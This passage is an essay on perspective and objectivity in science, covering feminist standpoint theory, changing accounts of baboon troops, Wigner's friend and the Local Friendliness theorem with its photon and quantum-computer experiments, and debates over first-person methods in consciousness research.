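Feminist philosophers and historians of science had already examined this question in the 1980s. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway attacked what she called the "god trick" of seeing everything from nowhere. She thought people who claim such a view usually hide a particular position, often a powerful one, and so avoid answering for it. She also rejected relativism, because someone who treats all positions as equal avoids answering for her own too. Objectivity, in her account, requires people to say where they are looking from and to connect their partial views with those of others. She did not think oppressed people automatically see more truly, and wrote that their standpoints also need critical examination.

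The philosopher Sandra Harding asked which errors ordinary scientific methods can remove. If one researcher in a group has a prejudice, the others will probably notice it when they repeat the work. If they all share the prejudice, repeating the work will only confirm it. Harding's remedy, which she called "strong objectivity", was to study researchers as critically as the things they research. She also proposed beginning some inquiries from the lives of people whom the researchers' institutions had excluded. A hospital that wants to know why patients miss appointments, for example, might start with those who have to take two buses, and use their experience to suggest questions without assuming that it settles the answers.

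The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, which people who share them seldom notice. She concluded that a community is more objective the better it exposes these assumptions to criticism. It needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and some shared standards that critics can appeal to. Its members must sometimes change their minds in response, and they must not ignore a good argument because of who makes it. These conditions do not guarantee truth, and Longino later added that a claim counts as knowledge only if it also conforms to its object well enough for the community's purposes.

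### What changed in the study of baboons

Primatology, the study of apes, monkeys and their relatives, is often used as an example, and Haraway wrote a long history of it. In 1961 the American anthropologists Sherwood Washburn and Irven DeVore published an influential account of baboons on the Kenyan savannah. They described a troop that depended on its large males, who ranked themselves by dominance, kept order and defended the mothers and infants. Many people took this as a clue to early human society.

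Thelma Rowell watched baboons in a Ugandan forest in the same decade but saw little sign of a male hierarchy. Older females largely determined where the troop went, and when the troop fled danger, the males ran ahead while mothers carrying infants came last. Her baboons lived among trees they could climb, so the animals may have differed as well as the observers. But Shirley Strum, who began studying savannah baboons in Kenya in 1972, also found that males came and went while the females and their relatives formed the stable core of the troop.

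Methods changed too. Many early observers wrote down whatever caught their attention. If a troop has 20 fights between males and 20 quarrels between females in a day, and an observer notices 16 of the loud fights and 4 of the quiet quarrels, her notes will suggest that conflicts between males are four times as common. Jeanne Altmann, in *Observational Study of Behavior* (1974), recommended following one animal at a time for a fixed period and recording all its behavior of the relevant kind. If the observer chooses the animals by a schedule, quiet ones get as much attention as noisy ones.

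The investigators, their questions, their methods and the length of their studies all changed, and nobody can rerun history to measure how much each contributed. The explanation is not simply that women saw what men had missed, because Japanese researchers, most of them men, had reported in the 1950s that young macaques inherit their rank from their mothers. They had identified individual monkeys and followed families for years. Men also took part in the later research on baboons.

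One objection is that all this concerns discovery, or how people arrive at an idea, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished from how they justify it. A woman may have been more likely to wonder what female baboons were doing, but anyone can use Altmann's method, and the results are true or false whoever collects them.

Longino replies that background assumptions also affect justification. Records of fights between males are good evidence about how a troop works only if those fights hold the troop together. Researchers who all took this for granted had no reason to test it, so they thought their account had better support than it did. Critics with a different background can expose such an assumption, which strengthens the remaining evidence as well as adding hypotheses.

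This is a good reply about justification, but it does not make truth depend on social position. It even assumes that some truths are independent of social position, because the critics complain that earlier observers overlooked relationships the females already had. Some of the vocabulary may be perspectival, since "males dominate the troop" and "females lead the troop" sound like rival views from two standpoints. But a single observer can record both if the first means that males win most fights with females and the second means that females usually choose the route.

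### Standpoints and frames of reference

A community's standpoint and a physical frame of reference have little in common except that people call both of them perspectives. Dieks (2025) separates the two in *Perspectives in physics*. Communities of physicists differ in how much they value simplicity, accuracy, fruitfulness and the like. For example, physicists can make every prediction of classical electrodynamics from the electric and magnetic fields alone, so someone who prizes economy might leave out the additional quantities called potentials, which later proved crucial to quantum electrodynamics. That disagreement is about how to do physics, whereas if a physical property is relative to a reference system, the relation holds regardless of anyone's values or judgement.

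There are also exact rules for converting measurements between frames of reference. Karl can calculate his 12.5 seconds from Ann's figures and his own speed, and neither of them needs to correct anything. No formula converts Washburn and DeVore's account of baboons into Strum's, and someone who compares the two may decide that one is better. Such accounts, unlike frames of reference, can also be prejudiced and can improve under criticism.

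So evidence for one kind of perspective is not evidence for the other. *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* notes that physicists who treat measurement results as relative to an observer generally take quantum theory itself to be valid for everyone, whatever their culture, while most perspectival realists deny that facts are relative to observers. The paper also suggests why the physical version is easier to keep stable. People can compare perspectives only if something connects them, and the laws of physics connect frames of reference. If theories are themselves perspectives, a more general theory must connect them. That theory either is not from a perspective or must itself be connected to its rivals.

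## Does quantum physics make facts themselves relative to a perspective?

Covoni and Rovelli believe that quantum physics gives reason to treat all facts as relative, much as mechanics did for speed. Their case begins with quantities that seem to have no value until something interacts with them.

The spin of an electron is an example. A physicist who measures it vertically always gets "up" or "down", and she writes the corresponding states as |↑⟩ and |↓⟩. She can also prepare an electron in a superposition of the two:

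(|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2.

The probability of each result is the square of the number in front of it, here 1/√2, so she will get "up" half the time. If she measures these electrons horizontally instead, every one of them gives "right". In a batch where half the electrons were in the up state and half in the down state, only half would give "right", because an electron in either state has a ½ chance of doing so. Her electrons are therefore not a mixture of up and down states that she just can't tell apart. Covoni and Rovelli describe the vertical spin of an electron in this superposition as having no value.

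### Wigner's friend

Textbooks give two rules for how quantum states change. While a system is isolated, its state changes smoothly and superpositions survive. When someone measures it, the state "collapses" to the one that matches the result. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a case where both rules seem to apply at once. His friend measures the vertical spin of an electron inside a sealed laboratory while he waits outside.

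Suppose the friend sees "up". By the collapse rule, she and the electron are now in the state

|up⟩ |↑⟩,

where |up⟩ is the state of a friend who has seen "up". Wigner applies the other rule to the whole laboratory. An electron that started in |↑⟩ would have left the friend in |up⟩, and one that started in |↓⟩ would have left her in |down⟩. Since this electron started in a superposition of the two, Wigner's state is

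(|up⟩ |↑⟩ + |down⟩ |↓⟩)/√2.

This state gives the friend no definite result. Wigner cannot treat it as mere ignorance of a result the friend already has, because the two lead to different predictions. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) explain in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* that he could in principle test whether the laboratory is in this joint state. The answer will always be "yes" if his description is right, but it would be "yes" only half the time if the laboratory were really in |up⟩ |↑⟩ or |down⟩ |↓⟩.

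The friend could even pass Wigner a note reading "I have seen a definite result". Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, credit this point to the physicist David Deutsch. The note doesn't reveal which result she saw, so it need not disturb the superposition. Wigner would then have her word that she saw a single result, even though the quantum state he assigns doesn't contain one.

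The two descriptions contradict each other only if quantum theory applies to observers and collapse is an objective physical process. Someone who rejects objective collapse can still think the friend's result is a plain fact that Wigner's state leaves out. A more recent theorem shows what else they would have to reject.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

Bong and colleagues built on an extended version of the story by the physicist Časlav Brukner. They made these assumptions, which together they call Local Friendliness:

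- Absoluteness of observed events: when someone observes an event, it has one definite outcome, which is a fact for everyone and not only relative to some person or system.
- No superdeterminism: a free choice of what to measure is uncorrelated with events that came before it.
- Locality: a free choice does not change the probability of a distant event that no light signal from it could reach in time.

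They proved that no theory satisfying all of these can match quantum theory's predictions if somebody can perform arbitrary quantum operations on an observer and her surroundings.

A version with only one friend is enough to show why. Charlie, in a sealed laboratory, and Bob, far away, each receive one particle of an entangled pair, meaning the pair's joint state cannot be split into a state for each particle. Charlie measures his particle and gets + or −. Alice, outside his laboratory, can then ask Charlie what he got and record that as her own result. Or she can reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, including his memory of the result, and measure the particle in another way. Bob chooses between two ways of measuring his particle.

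Alice and Bob succeed if their results match, with one exception. If Alice reverses the laboratory and Bob uses his second method, they succeed if their results differ. There are four combinations of choices, and Local Friendliness limits how often they can succeed:

1. Charlie's result exists in every run, even if Alice later erases it. Consider the runs where it is +. Because the choices are free, these make up the same share of the runs for every combination.
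2. In these runs, let Bob's chance of getting + be p with his first method and q with his second. By locality, neither depends on what Alice does.
3. When Alice asks Charlie, her result is +, so the chances of success are p and q.
4. When she reverses the laboratory, let her chance of getting + be m. By locality, m doesn't depend on Bob's method. Her result can match his first-method result at most 1 − |m − p| of the time, and can differ from his second-method result at most 1 − |m − (1 − q)| of the time.
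5. Whatever m is, these two limits add up to at most 3 − p − q.
6. The four chances of success therefore add up to at most 3, and the same reasoning works for the runs where Charlie gets −. On average, Alice and Bob can succeed at most 75 per cent of the time.

Quantum theory predicts 85.4 per cent for the best choice of measurements.

The same limit appears in John Bell's 1964 theorem, but Bell also had to assume that hidden factors shared by the particles explain all the correlations between distant results. Step 4 allows any correlation between Alice's and Bob's results. *A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments* (2023) confirms that the assumptions used here are strictly weaker than both Bell's and Brukner's. Brukner had assigned values to measurements that nobody carried out, so a critic could reply that an unperformed experiment has no result. That reply doesn't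 work here, because Charlie always performs his measurement.

Step 3 relies on an unlisted assumption, that Charlie's answer matches what he saw. This is open to doubt under one interpretation of quantum theory, though hardly anyone would otherwise think to question it.

### Can a photon be a friend?

Nobody can reverse a measurement made by a human being, so experimenters have used much simpler friends. In the experiment by Bong and colleagues, the friend was the path of a photon. A crystal sent the photon along one of two paths depending on its polarisation (the direction in which the light vibrates), so the path recorded the polarisation. The researchers put in a mirror and detected which path the photon had taken, which corresponds to asking the friend for the result. To reverse the measurement, they let the paths recombine. They collected about 91,000 photon pairs for each combination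 of settings, and varied the share of the light that was in the ideal entangled state. At a share of 0.80, the results violated a Bell inequality but none of the limits set by Local Friendliness. At 0.87 they also violated one of those limits, and at a still higher share they violated another that is not a Bell inequality.

*Quantum violation of Causal Friendliness in the instrumental scenario* (Polino, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) changed the set-up so that Alice's result determines how Bob's photon is measured. Distance then no longer rules out an influence from one to the other, so the team instead assumed that Alice's choice affects Bob's result only through her own result. On their scale, the limit is 2 and quantum theory allows up to 2.414; they measured 2.266 ± 0.002. Their friend was again the path of a photon, and they did not close the detection loophole, which arises because detectors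 miss some photons and the ones they detect may not be typical.

These results refute Local Friendliness only if a photon's path counts as an observer. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, consider this open to reasonable doubt and tried to measure how close a friend comes to being an observer. Their measure, the branch factor, is roughly how many more elementary operations it takes to swap the friend's two possible records than to tell them apart. A friend made of 17 quantum bits that all store the same result has a branch factor of 16, because swapping the records means flipping all 17 bits, while reading one is enough to tell them apart. A single photon has a branch factor of 0. Zeng and colleagues found violations on quantum computers for branch factors up to 16.

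A large branch factor shows that a record is hard to undo, but not that anything makes use of it. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, therefore gave their friends something to do. They ran small programs on an IBM quantum computer, and to reverse a friend they had to undo all of its actions as well as its record. Converted to Alice and Bob's rate of success, where the limit is 75 per cent, their results were:

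| Friend | What it does with its result | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex agent | Sets a switch to match | 80.8% |
| Guessing agent | Predicts a second measurement | 80.4% |
| Fixed-stake agent | Always bets the same amount | 79.7% |
| Betting agent | Bets more when the odds are better | 78.8% |

All four friends reached about 85 per cent in simulations without noise, so the figures probably fall because longer programs accumulate more errors. The whole experiment, including the random choices, ran on one chip, so the researchers could not guarantee locality or free choice.

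Laux and Cavalcanti point out that any such experiment tests Local Friendliness together with an assumption about what counts as observing. If a system observes whatever it gains information about, the photon experiments already count against Local Friendliness, apart from their loopholes. Anyone who wants to keep Local Friendliness has to require something more of an observer, and can be asked to specify it. The most convincing friend proposed so far is a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that it would need about 10¹⁹ error-corrected quantum bits. Reversing it would also require controlling its surroundings. *Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios* (2025) reports no violation when the outside observers measure only the particles and the friends.

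So far, quantum theory has made correct predictions about small systems that keep records. Expecting it to be correct about Charlie too is a reasonable extrapolation, since nobody has found a size at which the theory fails. But experiments have not yet ruled out the view that collapse happens somewhere between the scale of a photon and that of a person.

### Facts relative to a physical system

Rovelli proposed relational quantum mechanics in 1996, long before these theorems. In this interpretation, the friend's "up" is a fact relative to her, but not relative to Wigner until he interacts with her or the electron. *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* (2021) bases the interpretation on the ideas that a system can provide only a finite amount of relevant information and that one can always get new information from it. A physicist who knows that an electron's spin is up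 knows all there is to know about its spin. She can still learn something new by measuring it along a horizontal axis, but then she can no longer rely on "up".

Covoni and Rovelli define a relative fact with ordinary probability. If p(a, b) is the probability that a and b are both the case, then the probability of a given b is

p(a|b) = p(a, b)/p(b),

and a is a fact relative to b if this equals 1. Di Biagio and Rovelli (2025), in *Relative Information, Relative Facts*, give an example with two perfectly correlated bits. Robert is either at home or at his office, with equal probability, and Mary knows which. The probability that he is at home and Mary has "home" in mind is ½, the probability of "office" for both is ½, and the mixed cases have probability 0. Someone who has not spoken to Mary can give "Robert is at home" only a probability of ½. But given that Mary has "home" in mind, the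 probability is ½ ÷ ½ = 1. Robert's location is thus a fact relative to Mary, though not relative to the person who has yet to ask her.

Di Biagio and Rovelli get the same numbers when they replace Mary with Robert's smartphone, so the calculation does not depend on her mind. In their view, even the vertical spin of an electron has a perspective, which consists of the facts relative to it. They do not call the spin an observer, because observers also need things like stable records and a way to communicate.

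No real correlation is perfect, so they count something as a fact when the probability is close enough to 1 for the purpose at hand. This lets them treat measurement as gradual. In their model, an instrument's information about a particle grows smoothly from zero to its maximum, reaching half the maximum halfway through the measurement. Collapse looks sudden only because people set a threshold for calling something a fact.

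The definition is clear, but it does not support the fact thesis by itself. Robert is in one place whatever Mary or his phone has recorded, and "a fact relative to Mary" means only that someone who knew Mary's state could be certain of that fact. Di Biagio and Rovelli argue that every fact is relative because information always exists in some physical variables. This repeats the embeddedness argument, which shows that information needs a physical medium but does not rule out non-relative facts for the information to be about.

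Quantum theory adds a limit on which facts can belong to the same perspective. Physicists can entangle two electrons so that their vertical spins always match and their horizontal spins do too. The second electron's vertical spin is then a fact relative to the first one's vertical spin, and its horizontal spin is a fact relative to the first one's horizontal spin. No perspective contains both facts, because no electron can have a definite vertical and a definite horizontal spin in the same quantum state. An earlier version of relational quantum mechanics attached facts to whole systems, and critics noticed that incompatible quantities could then be facts relative to one system at the same time. Di Biagio and Rovelli now attach a perspective only to a set of variables that can have values together.

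In Robert's case, we can always assume that there is a complete list of where everything is, and that people know different parts of it. The quantum theorems still allow such a list, but only if we accept certain other consequences. The argument for relative facts is that those consequences are unacceptable.

### How can observers compare their results?

Science depends on people telling each other what they found. Suppose Wigner opens the laboratory, asks his friend what she saw and hears "up". According to relational quantum mechanics, it is now a fact relative to Wigner that she reported "up". But if facts hold only relative to a system, it is unclear what guarantees that she saw "up" relative to herself. Without such a guarantee, readers could not learn what experimenters saw from their published measurements, which are the evidence for quantum theory.

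Di Biagio and Rovelli reply that perspectives come to agree through ordinary interactions. Suppose A records the value of a quantum bit and B then checks either A's record or the bit. The joint state becomes

(|0⟩ |a₀⟩ |b₀⟩ + |1⟩ |a₁⟩ |b₁⟩)/√2,

and in each of its terms the bit and both records match. If B had measured an incompatible quantity of the bit instead, B would not have learned what A recorded, and A's record would no longer match the bit. In everyday life, light and air carry off countless copies of a pointer's position, so everyone who looks finds the same reading. Experimenters can test for such agreement. *Closing objectivity loophole in Bell tests on a public quantum computer* (2025) describes a Bell test that counted only results on which several observers were unanimous. It still violated Bell's inequality, although there were also signs of unwanted signals between the parts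 of the machine.

This explains why Wigner will never hear his friend report "up" and then find the electron down. It does not connect what he hears with what she saw from her own perspective. Di Biagio and Rovelli advise against asking what the friend "really" saw. They compare the question to asking whether something is really moving, and hold that nobody could answer it even in principle. The comparison is weak in two ways. First, Ann and Karl, the two travellers who disagreed about the time between two flashes, could each calculate the other's figures, whereas Wigner has no formula for calculating his friend's result from his own. Second, the friend can answer the question, although nobody can check that the answer Wigner hears is the one she gave.

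In 2022 Rovelli and the philosopher Emily Adlam proposed adding the missing guarantee to the theory. If Alice has measured something and her record is still intact, anyone who measures the record will find the value she found. This solves the problem, because reports become evidence of what other people observed. But a link between two perspectives is not a fact relative to only one of them, so the fact thesis now has an exception.

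The link also makes the Local Friendliness theorem apply again. If there is a fact about what Charlie saw relative to Charlie, and Alice learns that same result when she asks, the argument for the 75 per cent limit works as before. Anyone who accepts such links and expects Alice and Bob to exceed the limit must give up locality or free choice. Di Biagio and Rovelli now list "the collection of all relative facts", along with hidden variables, among unobservable additions that lead to nonlocality or superdeterminism, and they advise doing without it. Rovelli's interpretation can therefore keep either locality or a guarantee that reports are accurate, but apparently not both.

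### Healey and Zwirn

Healey's pragmatist account limits the relativity of facts instead. In his view, a quantum state is a guide to what anyone in a certain physical situation should expect from a system, not a description of the system, so Wigner and his friend can both be right to use different states. A claim about a result has a definite meaning only where the result has left so many traces in its surroundings that the alternatives can no longer interfere with each other. Results are therefore relative to an environment, but people on Earth share one, so Healey considers their results objective enough for science. He objects that Rovelli's facts, which are relative to any system, undermine the evidence for quantum theory.

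This is a kind of agreement within a shared perspective, much like what Evans offered in response to the same theorems. It works well for every experiment anyone has carried out, but it is less satisfying for Charlie, whose laboratory is its own environment. His result was a fact relative to that environment, which keeps no trace of it after Alice reverses the laboratory.

Zwirn (2026), in *Reading Convivial Solipsism*, defends a more radical view. In convivial solipsism, quantum theory applies to everything and nothing ever physically collapses. A measurement happens in an observer's perception, which picks out one term of the superposition at random. A statement such as "the friend saw up" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a perspective. "From Wigner's perspective, the friend saw up" and "From the friend's perspective, she saw down" are both complete, and both can be true.

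So Zwirn is the one who rejects step 3 of the argument, in which Charlie's answer matches what Charlie saw. Zwirn calls this assumption Tracking and denies that it holds in general. He insists that his view isn't solipsism, because other observers exist and have their own experiences. It is "convivial" because the reports that reach any one observer are consistent with each other.

That consistency has some value, because an observer can still test quantum theory against everything she sees or hears, including other people's reports, and the theory can pass. But she can no longer take a colleague's report as evidence of what the colleague experienced, which is why people ordinarily trust such reports. Zwirn also has difficulty stating his view. To say that Wigner and the friend have different results, he introduces a "Modeller", who compares perspectives without being an observer. He denies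 that this restores a God's-eye view, since no observer has access to the comparison. But Zwirn is an observer himself, and the comparison is part of his theory. It is hard to see from whose perspective the Modeller's statements would be true.

Unlike Rovelli's perspectives, Zwirn's belong to observers who have experiences. Rovelli and Zwirn agree that observed events are not absolute, but they disagree about what the events are relative to.

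### Strong and moderate perspectivalism

In *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism*, Adlam (2024) distinguishes two claims that are often conflated in such views. Strong physical perspectivalism applies the fact thesis to physics, holding that all facts about physical reality are relative to a physical perspective. Moderate physical perspectivalism holds this only for "empirically meaningful" facts, which describe the world in terms of what a realistic observer could directly experience. It allows other facts, usually abstract ones, that are not relative to any perspective. For example, the result Wigner will get when he tests the laboratory is relative to his perspective, but the rules that relate his perspective to his friend's need not be.

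She thinks that physics supports the moderate view. In general relativity, "the pendulum is at the bottom of its swing" is not physically meaningful until someone adds what a certain clock reads at that moment. But the relation between pendulum and clock is the same in every coordinate system. Physicists also write the theory's equations in terms of tensors, which contain what observers in every frame of reference would measure and don't require choosing a frame first. Some approaches to quantum gravity likewise use one overall state from which physicists can derive the description relative to each system.

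Adlam also argues that nobody can state the puzzle of Wigner's friend without comparing the two perspectives from outside. The puzzle arises only because both Wigner and his friend should find what quantum theory predicts, which is a claim about both of them. A strong perspectivalist could legitimately answer that she grants the comparison only for the sake of argument, to show that absolute facts lead to trouble. But she presumably also believes that quantum theory is right for everyone, and she still has to say from which perspective that is true.

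People often defend strong perspectivalism out of modesty, since every observer has limited access to reality. Adlam replies that on the strong view nobody can express this modesty. "Reality has features that are missing from my perspective" cannot be a fact relative to my perspective, because those features are missing from it. It can be a fact relative to someone else's perspective only if a link between the two gives that perspective access to mine. The objection is good but not conclusive. Someone who has often learned new things can expect, from her own perspective, to learn more. This expectation falls short of a fact about what she is missing now, but it may be as much modesty as Covoni and Rovelli need.

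The argument from relativity seems stronger because it rests on how successful theories work. It also fits the example of Ann and Karl, who measured different times and distances but agreed on the interval.

### What each interpretation gives up

Physicists can respond to the Local Friendliness theorem in several ways, and many of them keep absolute facts. Bong and colleagues and Polino and colleagues survey the main options:

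| Interpretation | Are observed results absolute? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot-wave theory (Bohmian mechanics) | Yes | Locality, since Alice's choice can directly affect Bob's result |
| Objective collapse | Yes | The standard quantum rules for large systems, so that nobody could reverse a real observer |
| Superdeterminism or backward causation | Yes | The independence of choices from earlier events |
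| Many worlds | No | Single results, since each result occurs in its own branch |
| QBism | No | Results that are more than one agent's experience |
| Relational quantum mechanics | No | Results that hold for more than the systems that record them |
| Convivial solipsism | No | The match between what people report and what they experienced |

The entries that keep absolute results have serious drawbacks. Pilot-wave theory is hard to reconcile with relativity, and Bong and colleagues noted that nobody had produced a superdeterministic or backward-causal theory with all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Only objective collapse predicts that real observers will never violate the limit, although Polino and colleagues say this depends on the particular model and on what the friend is made of. If Alice and Bob exceeded 75 per cent with a friend whom everyone accepted as an observer, the result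 would count against objective collapse. It would not decide between the other entries, which all allow the violation.

Even a physicist who gives up absolute results is not committed to the fact thesis. The theorem assumes that *every* observed event is absolute, so denying this assumption means only that some are not. In the many-worlds interpretation, results are relative to branches, but the quantum state of the whole universe is not relative to anything. The theorem also has consequences only if Alice and Bob actually succeed more than 75 per cent of the time. They find this out by meeting afterwards and combining their records, and the physicists who cite the figure treat it as a fact for all of them.

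## Are scientific accounts of minds made from a point of view?

Psychologists who study experience have experiences of their own, and the Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela argued in *Neurophenomenology* (1996) that we have no idea what the mental could be apart from our own experience of it. By contrast, a creature without a heart could learn what a heart is the way cardiologists do, from diagrams and dissections. Psychologists also can't look at another person's experience as a surgeon looks at a heart, so they have to rely on what people report.

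A concept that someone takes from her own case need not be even partly about her, so this does not establish the content thesis. Ann may have learned what pain is from a toothache, but when she says "Karl is in pain", she is talking about Karl, and whether that is true doesn't depend on who says it. Perhaps only creatures with experiences could understand the sentence. If so, it would be from the point of view of anything that has experiences, which every psychologist shares with every subject.

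### How things seem to someone else

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the ordinary methods of science were enough for studying experience. *Who's On First?* (Dennett, 2003) explains his version of these methods, which he called heterophenomenology, meaning the phenomenology of another person. An experimenter records the sounds a subject makes and the buttons she presses, interprets them as statements, and works out from them what she believes about her experience. These beliefs describe how things seem to her, and she has complete authority over how things seem but no authority over what is actually happening in her.

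Psychologists already work this way, according to Dennett. They test what subjects say about their own minds instead of simply believing it. In one experiment, Roger Shepard asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Most said they solved the problem by turning one drawing in their imagination. Shepard found that they took longer to answer when the angle was larger, by about a second for every 60 degrees in practised subjects. This fitted the reports, but critics soon found other explanations for the timing, and the argument went on for decades.

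Dennett's best example is an experiment whose subjects cannot tell whether they were conscious of a word. Experimenters flash "cold" on a screen and immediately cover it with a pattern. People asked to complete a word beginning with "fri" are then more likely than usual to choose "frigid", although they sincerely say they saw no word. They may have been conscious of "cold" for a moment and forgotten it, or they may never have been conscious of it, and it would seem the same to them either way. Dennett thought a theory that had succeeded elsewhere might decide the matter, for instance by identifying features that people can detect only consciously. The subjects would then learn from scientists whether they had been conscious of the word.

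The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that the data should be the experiences themselves, not people's judgements about them. Dennett replied that an experience you don't believe you had is as inaccessible to you as it is to the experimenter. He added that if you believe in an experience you never had, the belief is what needs explaining. The first half of this reply needs some qualification, because something that is inaccessible to a person now may become accessible with practice. For example, someone who learns to recognise tannin in wine may think, perhaps correctly, that she had been tasting it all along.

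David Chalmers and Max Velmans prefer to trust people's reports unless there is a specific reason to doubt them, a method Velmans calls critical phenomenology. Dennett challenged them to name an experiment that their method allows and his forbids. Chalmers accepted that there isn't one, but said that he and Dennett interpret the results differently, because Chalmers treats reports as a guide to experience itself. In *Heterophenomenology versus critical phenomenology*, Velmans traces the disagreement to Dennett's view that felt qualities such as redness and itchiness do not really exist. Both sides have access to the same reports but disagree about what those reports are evidence of.

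### Training people to describe experience

Varela thought that most people are poor observers of their own experience, and that science needed trained ones. In the method he proposed, which he called neurophenomenology, a person first suspends her usual beliefs about the experience she is having. She then attends to it closely, imagines how it might vary, and describes, in terms other people can check, what stays the same. She practises until she can do this reliably. Varela hoped that such descriptions and the findings of brain science would constrain each other, with neither taking priority.

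Varela knew that psychologists had tried something similar a century earlier. Their laboratories disagreed about whether people need mental images to solve problems, and their subjects' reports came to reflect the theories of whoever ran the study. His instruction to suspend one's beliefs was meant to prevent this, but it depends on people noticing which beliefs they hold.

In a later paper also called *Neurophenomenology*, Antoine Lutz and Evan Thompson illustrate the programme with a pilot study from 2002. Four people watched a pattern of dots in which a three-dimensional shape would appear. They had practised describing how ready they felt just before the shape appeared, and had developed categories such as steady readiness and distraction. When the researchers sorted the brain recordings by these categories, they found different patterns of synchrony that averaging all the trials would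 have hidden.

None of this conflicts with heterophenomenology, since Dennett had no objection to training subjects. Varela went further, insisting that accounts of experience should help validate theories of the brain and not serve merely as a heuristic. But Lutz and Thompson use the word "heuristic" to describe the role of these accounts in the research. Varela also accepted that training changes a person's experience, and he saw no harm in this because he did not believe in a standard of normal experience. Yet a trained person's report may then be accurate about her own experience and wrong about everyone else's. Researchers could look into this by giving trained and untrained people the same task.

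Varela replied to people who distrust first-person accounts that third-person accounts also come from scientists with bodies and social lives, which is the origin thesis again. He concluded that a clear method and a community that can check the results make an account rigorous, a standard Dennett could accept.

### Does science forget experience?

Thompson later took part in a broader criticism of science. In *The Blind Spot*, a 2019 essay that became a book of the same title in 2024, Frank, Gleiser and Thompson argue that people who think science offers a God's-eye view have forgotten the human experience it depends on. The book describes lived experience as "both the point of departure and the point of return for science" (quoted in Nautilus, *What Science Forgets*, 2024). For example, people felt warm and cold long before anyone built a thermometer, and they still have to look at a thermometer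 to learn anything from it.

The book applies this to consciousness. According to Closer To Truth's *Frank/Gleiser/Thompson's “The Blind Spot”*, there is "no way to step outside consciousness and measure it against something else". Consciousness depends on a body in the world, but people know about bodies and the world only through consciousness. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson call this a strange loop. They reject both reducing consciousness to physical processes and treating it as a separate substance, and they recommend neurophenomenology instead.

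*More science-dissing from two scientists and a philosopher* (2019), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, responded to the original essay. Coyne thought the essay ran science down in a familiar way, by claiming that science can't give an objective view of reality because reality always reaches us through consciousness. When the book came out, Times Higher Education's *Beware the public backlash from ‘science triumphalism’* raised the question of what could be "triumphalist" about stating facts based on evidence. Its objection was to an overbearing way of presenting science to the public.

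Coyne is right to resist the claim as he states it. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading. The person needs their eyes to read it, but it measures the water. They need experience to find out the temperature, but that experience isn't part of what they find out.

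The criticism would be much more serious for a science of consciousness, because experience is its subject. Someone with a perfect record of a person's brain activity, but no reports of experience from anyone, would not know which part of that activity went with seeing a face. But Dennett, Varela and most researchers in the field start from such reports. If they have a blind spot, it is more likely to be in how they choose and interpret their experiments.

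### Predicting the conclusion from the method

To look for evidence of this, Yaron and colleagues (2022) collected 412 experiments, described in 365 articles from 2001 to 2019, which researchers had related to at least one of four theories of consciousness. For each experiment, they trained a computer program on the methods of all the others, then used it to predict which theories that experiment supported. They gave the program none of the results, but its predictions were 80 per cent accurate.

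Because some theories have many more supporting experiments than others, someone who knew only how often each theory received support would already have been right 68 per cent of the time. Knowing the methods eliminated about two in five of the remaining errors.

The most useful clue to which theory an experiment supported was whether it compared states of consciousness, such as being awake and being under anaesthetic, or contents, such as seeing a word and failing to see it. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part. Of the experiments that supported this theory, 73 per cent compared contents. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is found mainly towards the back of the brain. Of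 the experiments that supported this second theory, 79 per cent compared states.

Cleeremans, in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, doubts that the predictions reveal a pervasive bias, because the theories may be about different aspects of consciousness and their supporters may therefore need different experiments. Mudrik (2025) also takes this possibility seriously, but warns that the difference in methods may lead researchers to confirm what they already believe. Yaron's team found some support for Cleeremans's suggestion. When they analysed experiments on states and contents of consciousness separately, the choice of technique or procedure predicted the conclusion only slightly better than chance, if at all.

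Other figures are harder to explain by researchers' different interests, which can account for why two groups run different experiments but not for why nearly everyone's experiments succeed. Only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged any theory, and only 7 per cent tested predictions from more than one. Experiments designed to test the workspace theory found signs of consciousness an average of 340 milliseconds after a stimulus, while those designed to test a rival theory that predicts earlier signs found them at 228 milliseconds.

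### Two rival theories and one experiment

The obvious remedy is for rivals to design an experiment together. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published a plan that supporters of both theories had approved, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The two sides agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and laboratories committed to neither theory ran the experiment. PsyPost, in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, calls this an achievement in itself because both theories are very abstract.

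Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. Participants had to watch for two particular pictures, so the researchers could separate brain activity related to seeing from activity related to the task. They scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

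| What the researchers looked for | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what someone sees | Best at the back; adding the prefrontal cortex doesn't help | The prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects; the direction a face was turned was clear at the back and almost absent at the front |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the picture does | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; at the front, bursts only when pictures appeared |
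| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Areas at the back with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither, on the measure chosen in advance |

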